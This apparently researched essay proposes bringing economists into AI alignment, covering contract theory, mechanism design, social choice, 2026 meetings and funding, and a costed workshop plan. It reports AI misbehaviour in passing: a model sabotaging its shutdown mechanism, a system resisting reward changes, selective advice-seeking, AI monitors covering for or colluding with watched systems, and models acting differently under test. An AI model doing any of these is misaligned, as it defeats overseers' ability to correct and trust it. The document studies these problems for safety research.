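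A developer also can't directly observe what aims training has produced. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write computer code with security holes. When later asked about trouble with a spouse, the model suggested hiring an assassin. The multitask argument predicts that an agent will neglect unrewarded work, but it gives no reason to expect this result, because it takes the agent's preferences as given.

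An employee can leave for another job, so her employer must offer terms at least as good as she would get elsewhere. The employer must also pay her more if her income is risky. An AI system has no other job to leave for, and raising its reward costs the developer nothing. The large part of contract theory that deals with how to share gains and risk therefore has no obvious counterpart in AI alignment.

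The teacher's fixed salary fails as a remedy for AI programs for a related reason. A teacher on a fixed salary will still turn up and teach, but a program that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from. Developers can weaken or broaden a reward, but they can't remove it and expect the program to keep learning the task.

Bargaining over terms might return with more capable systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought a powerful AI system might resist a change to its reward, so its designers would in effect have to buy it out. By 2025 this was less speculative. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism. These tests show that such behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it would happen in ordinary use.

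### Getting honest reports

Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the result the designer wants. Such rules can get people to reveal what they know. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, employers can't observe ability, but education is harder for less able workers, so employers can sort applicants by offering higher pay to the educated ones.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggested that an AI system's willingness to ask a human for advice could be a sign of good aims. If the human can replace the system's chosen action with a better one, a badly aligned system loses more by asking than a well-aligned one does. They also noted that a system could cheat by asking only when the answer makes little difference to it, so a designer would have to look at which decisions it brings to a human as well as how many.

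Other economists study how to use advice from an untrusted AI system. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, modeled a designer who uses an AI system to decide which patients to treat. Telling the system more about the patients makes it more useful if it is aligned and more dangerous if it isn't. Their model leaves out partial misalignment and, because the system makes only one decision, the chance to learn from experience. Piotr Dworczak and Alex Smolin have studied when a possibly misaligned adviser is still worth consulting.

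The UK AI Security Institute also wants economists to examine debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Its designers hope honesty is the winning strategy, and economists can look for the assumptions under which it isn't.

### Contracts for an agent with unknown options

Contract design is the study of which payments lead an agent to act well. A 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll is promising for AI because it applies when the principal doesn't know everything the agent can do. Carroll showed that the best contract is then linear, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of whatever she produces.

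Suppose the agent's share is half, and the principal knows of one project that yields $100 and costs the agent $10 in effort. The agent would keep $40 from it. She will switch to a project the principal doesn't know about only if that also leaves her with at least $40. Her half must then be at least $40, so the project must yield at least $80. The principal therefore gets at least $40, whatever other projects the agent could choose.

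The guarantee depends on the agent having no action that could badly hurt the principal. For example, the agent might have access to an effortless gamble with equal chances of gaining $200 and losing $1 million, where she gets half of any gain and bears none of the loss. She expects to make $50, so she takes the gamble, and the principal loses about $500,000 on average. The UK AI Security Institute has asked for the best mechanism when such actions are possible, which is the case that matters most for alignment.

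Computer scientists have also begun to use contract theory directly. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* treats the reward as the contract and the language model as the agent, and shows how to adjust the reward while the model answers questions.

### Conflicting preferences and bargaining

So far we have assumed that the principal is one person. An AI system with millions of users has to satisfy people who disagree, and social choice theory studies how to combine their preferences. Suppose three equally large groups of users each rank a brief answer, a cautious one and a detailed one.

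| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Brief | Cautious | Detailed |
| B | Cautious | Detailed | Brief |
| C | Detailed | Brief | Cautious |

Three groups of raters might compare a brief, a cautious and a detailed answer. If two groups prefer brief to cautious, two prefer cautious to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief, no reward function that gives each answer a single score can agree with all three majorities. More data will not help, because the raters have made no mistakes. Somebody has to decide whose preferences to override. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that some misalignment with some people's values is inevitable.

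Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes a project, led by the statistician and engineer John Duchi, on what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

AI systems may also bargain with one another on behalf of their owners. Economists have known since Thomas Schelling's work in 1960 that a party can gain by sending a negotiator who cares less about reaching a deal. An owner could give an AI agent almost any preferences, instead of having to find a person who already has them. Suppose two owners' agents are dividing $100. If one agent will refuse anything below $70 and the other will accept any offer, the stubborn agent's owner gets at least $70. If both owners choose the stubborn setting, they reach no deal and lose the $100. Hadfield and Koh warn of a "race to the bottom" of this kind.

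Agents can also co-operate too well. AI agents may be able to read each other's code, which would let them make credible promises that people can't. This could stop deals from falling through, but it could also help an AI system collude with another that developers have assigned to monitor it.

### Meetings in 2026

On 6 July 2026, the ACM Conference on Economics and Computation (EC) held a half-day workshop called Incentive-Based AI Alignment. SIGecom's *Workshops* (2026) lists the organisers as Nicole Immorlica of Yale and Microsoft Research, Eden Saig of Caltech, Alex Smolin of the Toulouse School of Economics, and Inbal Talgam-Cohen of Tel Aviv University. They planned plenary talks, short talks, posters and a discussion of research directions.

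Their call for papers covered where misaligned incentives come from, how markets can fail when AI systems are misaligned, and which economic tools might help. The market failures included many firms relying on the same system and collusion between pricing algorithms. The tools included contracts, monitoring, bargaining and social choice. Like WEIS, the workshop published no proceedings, but it also accepted recently published work.

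The workshop was one of ten that day. A morning session on mechanism design with language models suited the same audience, but the afternoon session on social choice ran at the same time as the workshop.

Economic ideas also appear at general alignment meetings. Gillian Hadfield and Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, spoke at the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) in March. But that series is mainly for machine learning researchers, and two speakers are weak evidence that economists attend.

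### Funding

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research in any relevant discipline. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of the applications. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, with contributions from companies, charities and other governments. That would average £450,000 a project if it all went to grants.

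AI alignment has attracted leading economic theorists. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, who co-wrote the 2004 WEIS paper on Trusted Computing, and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to apply mechanism and information design to alignment. One of their topics is "memory design", which concerns what developers let an AI system remember or forget. Smolin and Dworczak, an economist at Northwestern, won another grant for work on misalignment and trust, according to the Toulouse School of Economics' *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026). All four already worked on information and incentives, so the grants seem to have gone to economists whose work was already close to alignment.

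By late 2026 it was unclear when economists could next apply to the UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund. In February the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round, which the institute expected to open that summer. By August, however, the institute's *The Alignment Project* described applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Most of the fund's seven listed expert advisers are computer scientists, and none is an economist.

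The Cooperative AI Foundation funds related work on a smaller scale. It gave Ariel Procaccia of Harvard $233,264 for 2024 and 2025 to study how an AI system can serve a group of people rather than one person.

### How many economists this reaches

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a two-author guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests research questions on each of four risks: misaligned AI, concentrated power, the gradual loss of human influence, and harm that people cause deliberately or carelessly. One question is who should be liable when a developer's system hides its reasoning. Some of the questions came from language models and others from the UK AI Security Institute's agenda, so the list is not independent evidence of what economists want to study.

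The authors also suspect that economists may struggle to publish models of catastrophe because their field favors work on trade-offs. They give no evidence for this, but if they are right, it would add to the pressure that tenure already puts on young economists to stay close to the mainstream.

Nobody seems to have counted the economists working on alignment. The Alignment Project's grant announcements name four, which is a minimum because the fund supports 60 projects across several fields, including economics. The institute did not break down its applicants by discipline, and there are no published figures for attendance at the EC workshop or readership of the forum guide. Adding the groups together would count Smolin twice, since he holds a grant and helped to organise the workshop. The more than 200 people who signed "We Must Act Now" can't stand in for a count, because they include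 AI researchers and the statement is about the economy.

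## Planning a workshop that brings economists into AI alignment

An economist curious about alignment could already attend the half-day workshop at EC in July 2026, but an afternoon leaves little time to start a joint project. A two-day meeting like the first WEIS would give people more time. Its organisers could copy the 2002 format, with about 35 people, a short paper required for entry and a committee from several fields. They should also arrange data before the meeting, which WEIS never did, and have funding ready for the teams that form there.

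### Choosing the question

"Alignment" is too broad for 35 people who don't share a vocabulary. A better question is when one AI system will report another's misbehaviour. Some alignment proposals rely on AI systems to monitor one another, and researchers don't know when a monitor might cover for the system it watches. Economists have studied the same problem among people. In 1986 Jean Tirole modelled a supervisor whom a worker can bribe to hide bad work from the owner. Competition authorities also use economics to look for price-fixing between firms that never signed an agreement.

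Economists could not answer the question alone, because the conspirators they study want money and can't read each other's minds, whereas AI systems might in effect be able to. Two monitors may also be copies of the same model, so they can fail together without conspiring. Suppose each monitor misses one bad act in ten. Both will miss the same act only one time in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but one time in ten if their blind spots are identical. The UK AI Security Institute asks in its research agenda how to define the independence that such schemes need. An engineer would know why two systems resemble each other, and an economist could estimate how correlated their mistakes are and which rewards would lead one system to report the other.

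On this question, each field has something the other lacks, which is the test that Anderson and Varian's conversation in the car suggested. Researchers can also study the question on models that anyone can pay to use.

How much society should spend on alignment is a worse topic for the workshop, although governments might care about it more. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* mentions an estimate by the economist Charles Jones that it is worth spending at least 1% of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. An economist can make such an estimate without an engineer, as Gordon and Loeb did for firms' spending on security, but has to assume how much risk the money would remove.

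### The committee and the invitations

The first WEIS had one prominent economist on a committee of nine. The alignment workshop's committee could have four economists and four alignment researchers, with a chair from each group. One reader from each field should review every entry paper, and strong support from either should be enough to admit it. Economists on mixed panels tend to agree with one another, so a majority vote could exclude work that only the alignment researchers understand.

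Anderson and Varian used a search engine to find isolated authors, but organisers today can start with the literature reviews in recent economics papers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), which models an owner who delegates decisions to an AI system, cites several people who would suit the workshop. Ely and Szentes treat AI as software that spreads by natural selection. Chassang asks whether AI stays aligned with human welfare when many agents interact. Korinek and Balwit distinguish an AI system that serves its operator from one that serves society, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development.

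Conference programmes and course lists are other sources of people to invite. The *Economics of AI Conference* at IESE, a Spanish business school, in February 2026 included a paper on AI safety and competition by Doh-Shin Jeon of the Toulouse School of Economics. Roth's graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, combines classic economics, such as John Harsanyi's 1955 work on social welfare, with research on training language models from human feedback. His students might apply, and a few of his readings would give both groups some common preparation.

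The Alignment Project turned down more than 700 applications, and the UK AI Security Institute could forward the workshop's call to those applicants without revealing who they are.

All these people already work on AI, so inviting only them would repeat the main weakness of WEIS, which seems to have drawn mostly people already close to its subject. The organisers should keep four of the economists' places for newcomers who study cartels, auditing or fraud.

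### Size, entry and credit

With 12 economists and 23 others, the meeting has 12 × 23 = 276 possible pairs of an economist and a non-economist. An even split of 17 and 18 would raise this only to 306. SHB's organisers nevertheless aimed for half social scientists and half computer scientists, according to the grant database Grantome, and used grant money to bring social science faculty. Twelve economists are easier to recruit than 17 or 18, but leave less room for cancellations. If three drop out, the meeting loses 69 pairs, so the committee should have three more economists ready to come at short notice.

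The entry paper should be one or two pages, as in 2002. Applicants should describe something in their own work that they can't explain but that someone from the other field might be able to. An economist can do this without having done alignment research, and the committee can use the papers to decide who should meet.

WEIS's rule against proceedings is worth copying, as is EC's looser rule that lets authors submit papers already under review at a journal. Authors who want a quicker verdict could try The Unjournal, which arranges independent evaluations of research. Its *AI economics & governance* is a preliminary shortlist of papers it might evaluate. An evaluation would help readers judge a paper but is unlikely to count for much in an economist's tenure case.

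An alignment workshop should meet the day after an economics conference, much as the first WEIS followed the security researchers' symposium in Oakland. One possible partner is the Econometric Society, which publishes *Econometrica*. *Deadline tomorrow morning for Econometric Society conference on Economics and AI+ML* (2026) reposts the society's call for papers, which invited economists and computer scientists to a conference at Cornell on 16 and 17 June.

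### Data that economists could use

Security economists could study failures through records held outside the companies responsible, such as court cases and criminals' forum posts. An AI developer may hold the only record of how a system misbehaved in training or in a private test, and it decides what to publish. This is the most serious weakness in the comparison with security, and a workshop can't fix it through its choice of speakers.

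Some useful material is already public. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, publishes results from individual attempts at its tasks. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near misses. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations that people had with 25 language models in 2023.

| Kind of data | Example | Access terms | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation results | METR's task results | Free to download | They measure ability more than aims |
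| Incident records | AI Incident Database | Free to search and download | Most entries come from press reports, so private failures are missing |
| Transcripts of model behaviour | LMSYS-Chat-1M | Free after accepting a licence that forbids identifying people or passing on the data | The models are old, and most conversations are ordinary |
| Companies' test and monitoring logs | Held by each developer | By negotiation | The developer can refuse, or choose what to show |

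Economists can also produce their own evidence, which was harder in security. Nobody could rerun a phantom withdrawal, but a researcher can put the same AI system in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail. For the monitoring question, an economist could vary whether the monitor is told that it is judging a copy of itself. The UK AI Security Institute says grant holders in the Alignment Project could get cloud computing and credits for this kind of work. But an invented situation may not resemble real use, and a system may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

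The organisers should therefore ask at least one developer for a sample of monitoring logs before they announce the meeting. The developer could keep the records and run an economist's program on them itself, as IMPACT also allowed. The contract should give the developer 30 days to check the results for personal details and security risks, but no power to block a finding. If every developer refuses, the workshop can still go ahead with experiments on commercial models, and the organisers should tell participants about the refusals.

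### A worked example

This example has 35 places, 12 of them for economists, and a host that provides rooms for free. The costs and targets are assumptions, which organisers should replace once they have real quotations and applications.

#### Schedule

The call for the first Workshop on Economics and Information Security was circulating four months before the meeting, so a similar schedule is realistic. But only 46 days separated the deadline for entry papers from the opening session, which is short for anyone who needs a visa.

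| Step | 2002 | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Call goes out | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Entry papers due | Day 76 | Day 45 |
| Committee replies | Not known | Day 60 |
| Participants receive the papers and readings | Not known | Day 90 |
| Meeting opens | Day 122 | Day 122 |
| Committee awards money to new teams | None | Day 150 |

The four months don't include choosing the committee, finding a host or negotiating for data. Anderson and Varian spent October and November 2001 on the planning, and new chairs should allow at least two months for it.

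The committee should also agree on a second host before the first meeting, ideally one of its own members, as WEIS did informally for its first four moves. If a computer science department hosts the first year, a business school or economics department should host the second.

#### The two days

Organisers can strongly influence who works with whom. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied four meetings called Scialogs, each with about 50 to 60 early-career scientists and some senior ones. The organisers assigned people to discussion groups, and at the end participants formed teams and wrote grant proposals. Among pairs who had not known each other, about 15% of those who shared a session of three or four people wrote a proposal together, compared with 1.7% of those whom the organisers could equally well have put together but didn't.

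The organisers picked their schedule from many that their software rated as nearly equal. For one meeting, the researchers built 2,500 alternative schedules and found that the people who eventually collaborated would have spent less time together in more than 99% of them. This makes it unlikely that the software simply grouped people who would have teamed up anyway. Three of the six researchers worked for the foundation that runs the meetings, but the method is clear enough for others to repeat.

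Meeting as a group seems to matter more than meeting in pairs. In *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation*, Zajdela and Landry (2026) studied which groups of three at the same four meetings went on to work together. Half an hour together as a group of three was associated with 22 times higher odds of forming a team, compared with 2.4 times higher odds for a comparable amount of time when only two of the three had met. These are correlations from only 52 teams, so the exact multiples are unreliable.

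I would hold four rounds of half-hour sessions, each with 11 groups of three and one of two, and put one economist in every group. Each round would cover 23 of the 276 possible pairs of an economist and a non-economist, so four rounds could cover 92, or a third. On the second afternoon, I would let people choose whom to meet again and give them longer sessions, because a project needs more than half an hour.

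#### Cost

Grants for other meetings have varied widely. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $302,390 for one in-person workshop, according to its *Rethink Priorities AI Governance Workshop*. Longterm Wiki's *International Conference on Machine Learning — AI Governance Workshop* lists a grant of $12,545 for a workshop held alongside a large conference in 2025. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) granted $5,000 for about five students to travel to SHB in 2025, or about $1,000 each, according to NSF's *Travel*.

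| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' travel and hotels | 12 people at $2,000 | $24,000 |
| Students' travel and hotels | 8 people at $1,000 | $8,000 |
| Food | 35 people for two days at $100 a day | $7,000 |
| Organiser's pay | Half-time for four months at $5,000 a month | $20,000 |
| Website and printing | | $1,000 |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $6,000 |
| Total for the meeting | | $66,000 |
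| Money for new teams | 4 grants of $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | | $106,000 |

The other 15 participants would pay their own way. Supporting eight students is modest, since NSF supported 12 at WEIS in 2017. If the budget has to shrink, the organisers should cut the number of students before the grants for teams, because economists have good reasons to drop a side project once they get home, and $10,000 would pay for a research assistant or computing.

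#### Targets for joint papers

The two best benchmarks give very different estimates of how many pairs would work together. At the Scialogs, between 3.5% and 6.3% of possible pairs wrote a proposal together. The average, 4.6%, would give about 13 of the workshop's 276 pairs. A team of three drawn from both groups contains two cross-group pairs, so 13 pairs would mean about six teams. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* reports that in the Harvard experiment, meeting raised a pair's chance of applying together from 0.16% to 0.28%. At 0.28%, fewer than one of the 276 pairs would work together.

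The Scialog rate is probably too high for this workshop. Participants came to write proposals, and the foundation funded 25 of the 109 they submitted. The Harvard rate is probably too low, because those scientists met once, while this workshop's participants would spend two days on one question. Both studies counted applications, and many applications never become papers.

Reasonable targets are two joint drafts online after 12 months and three after 24, assuming six teams form, four receive money, and three of those finish. Only papers by at least one economist and one alignment researcher who had not written together before should count. The organisers should record existing collaborations when people apply, so that they don't take credit for papers already under way.

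#### When to stop

The organisers should stop running the workshop as a standalone event if the first meeting leads to fewer than two joint papers within 24 months. This rule will sometimes be wrong. If papers arrive independently, a workshop that averages three will produce fewer than two about 20% of the time. One that averages only 0.77, the number of pairs implied by the Harvard rate, will produce at least two about 18% of the time.

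The 24-month test comes after the second meeting, so the organisers also need an earlier check. If no team has a draft after 12 months and fewer than four of the 12 economists apply to return, the second host should replace the meeting with a session at an existing conference. Economists who still want to take part could attend that session.

### Other ways to recruit economists

A session inside an economics conference is the cheapest way to test interest. It would cost about as much as the 2025 conference workshop and could reach people who had already paid to travel. But alignment researchers rarely go to economics conferences, and the session would compete with everything else on the programme, as the alignment workshop did at EC.

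Alignment researchers could instead invite economists to their own meetings. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced the third in a series of two-day meetings, held in Berkeley in May 2026. The advertised speakers included Michael Muthukrishna, a professor of economic psychology, on cultural evolution and alignment. An economist who attends such a meeting learns what the hosts care about, which she might not at a session in her own field. But the hosts choose the topics, so she is more likely to comment on their questions than to find one that requires her expertise.

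Fellowships give economists time to work on alignment, which no meeting can. *Funding case AI Safety Camp 11* proposed $1,500 for each research lead and $1,000 for each team member in a three-month programme. Those sums suit students, but an assistant professor would need paid leave from teaching. If half a year's leave costs $50,000, 12 fellowships would cost $600,000. Kyle Myers found that scientists need a lot of money to change topic even slightly, which suggests that many economists would still decline.

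| Format | Approximate cost of reaching 12 economists | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone workshop | $66,000, or $106,000 with grants for teams | Starting joint projects | Busy economists must agree to an extra trip |
| Session at an economics conference | $13,000 | Testing interest | Few alignment researchers attend |
| Invitations to alignment meetings | $24,000 for travel | Teaching economists the subject | The hosts choose the questions |
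| Fellowships | $600,000 | Finishing long projects | Expensive, and hard to award well before people have met |

A standalone workshop is the best way to start joint work. Fellowships are more useful afterwards, when an economist has a partner and a research question. An organiser with only $20,000 should run a session at an economics conference and pay for five alignment researchers to attend.

### Where the comparison with security holds and where it fails

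The comparison with security is strongest for companies, because AI developers face much the same incentives as banks and software vendors. Researchers working separately had also begun to treat misalignment as an incentive problem before anyone brought them together, much as Camp, Gordon and Loeb had in security.

The comparison with security economics is weaker for the AI systems themselves. Security economists could assume that most online criminals want money and fear arrest, and they could test whether arrests worked. Contract theory also depends on a court or other outsider that can enforce promises. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) concerns an AI system so powerful that nobody could enforce a contract against it. Economists' usual remedies would then fail when people needed them most, so a modeller at the workshop should have to explain what happens if the AI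 system can ignore the rules.

The losses also differ in size and frequency. Card fraud happens every day in modest amounts, so researchers could count it and see whether a new rule reduced it. The most serious worry in alignment is a failure that might happen once, and data on small failures may be a poor guide to it. Even the Gordon-Loeb model excluded catastrophic losses. The monitoring question avoids this problem only because it concerns lapses that are small and frequent enough to measure.

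### Whether it is too late

Security economics grew slowly. Almost six years passed between the first WEIS and the first report for ENISA, and more than thirteen before the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre opened. At the same pace, a workshop in 2027 would lead to a government report in 2033 and a similar centre for collecting data in 2040. The economists' statement of July 2026 warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years", according to Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). If that is right, a centre that opened in 2040 would be too late.

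Some people who work on AI safety conclude that nobody should now try to build a new economics field. They would have supported such an effort five years ago, but would now rather fund practical projects that use economics as one perspective among several. A workshop on a single alignment question is close to what they want, because half its committee would be alignment researchers and it would not try to found a field.

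Parts of the security timetable could also be much shorter for AI alignment. Anderson's team finished the ENISA report seven months after the agency asked for bids, so most of the six years passed before any agency asked. Governments are already asking for this work, as the UK AI Security Institute's agenda shows. Organizers can't speed up data collection in the same way, because nobody can record in 2030 how AI systems behaved in 2027 if the logs are gone. That is a reason to start collecting now, whatever happens to the workshop.

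The objection is still strong for anyone who expects decisive changes within two or three years. Joint papers would arrive just as people were making the decisions, and few economists would have time to learn the subject. On that view, it makes more sense to fund economists who already work on alignment, or to hire them into the institutes that test AI systems, than to start a yearly meeting. The case for the workshop is much better if decisive changes are ten or more years away.

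A separate objection is that economists underrate AI. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, blames the way economists divide the economy into labour, meaning people, and capital, meaning things people own and use. An AI system that could found companies, do research and run copies of itself would fit neither category. Economists who use these words out of habit may therefore treat it as one more machine and never consider that it might act on its own.

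Some economists agreed in the comments, including a professor who wrote that colleagues typically assume AI will always be "a tool in people's hands". Another commenter replied that doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is usual across universities and doesn't come from learning economics. The post's author accepted that other fields make the same mistake. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more charitable, arguing that economists would think harder about the economics of very capable AI if they thought it was as close as AI scientists think it is, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

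The July statement, whose signatories include Nobel laureates, is some evidence that leading economists now take the possibility seriously. But it is only four sentences long, the word "may" commits its signatories to little, and they are a small part of the profession.

The disagreement matters less for a workshop than it seems to. An economist who doubts that superintelligence is coming can still measure whether one AI system covers for another today. Her doubts could even be useful if they lead her to look for simpler explanations of alarming results. They become a problem when she builds a model that assumes people stay in control and then presents their safety as a finding. Reviewers from alignment research should check every entry paper for that assumption.

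### Who pays

AI companies already fund some of the research that might criticise them. The Alignment Project's funders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, alongside governments and charities. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported that OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. Having several governments and rival companies involved makes it harder for one funder to steer the grants, but all the companies would benefit if researchers avoided some subjects, such as liability.

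People also move between universities and companies. Korinek, who helped to organise the July statement, is on leave from the University of Virginia to lead Anthropic's economic studies of transformative AI (Buie-Moltz, 2026, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). This doesn't make his work wrong, and he was writing about AI and the economy long before he took that role. But readers of a paper on who should pay for AI accidents would want to know if its author worked for a developer, so the workshop should list every speaker's employer and funding in the programme.

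Charities are less independent of AI companies than they look. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the largest donors to AI safety have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He also asked how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter on his draft passed on an AI model's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Such a fall could leave several of the workshop's likely funders short of money at the same time, so the organisers should have the second year's budget in hand before the first meeting.

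The workshop would cost $106,000, so a university, a research council and one foundation could pay for it without company money. The organisers should still invite company researchers, who know things that nobody else does, and give them a chance to answer their critics, as WEIS did with Microsoft during the dispute over Trusted Computing.

Refusing the companies' money won't make the research independent if it relies on their data. A company that dislikes a paper can decline to renew access, and the paper's author may lose years of work. Researchers who know this may avoid awkward questions without anyone asking them to. The data contract should run for a fixed term of at least three years. The workshop should also always include some papers that use no company records, so that participants can compare them with results based on company data.
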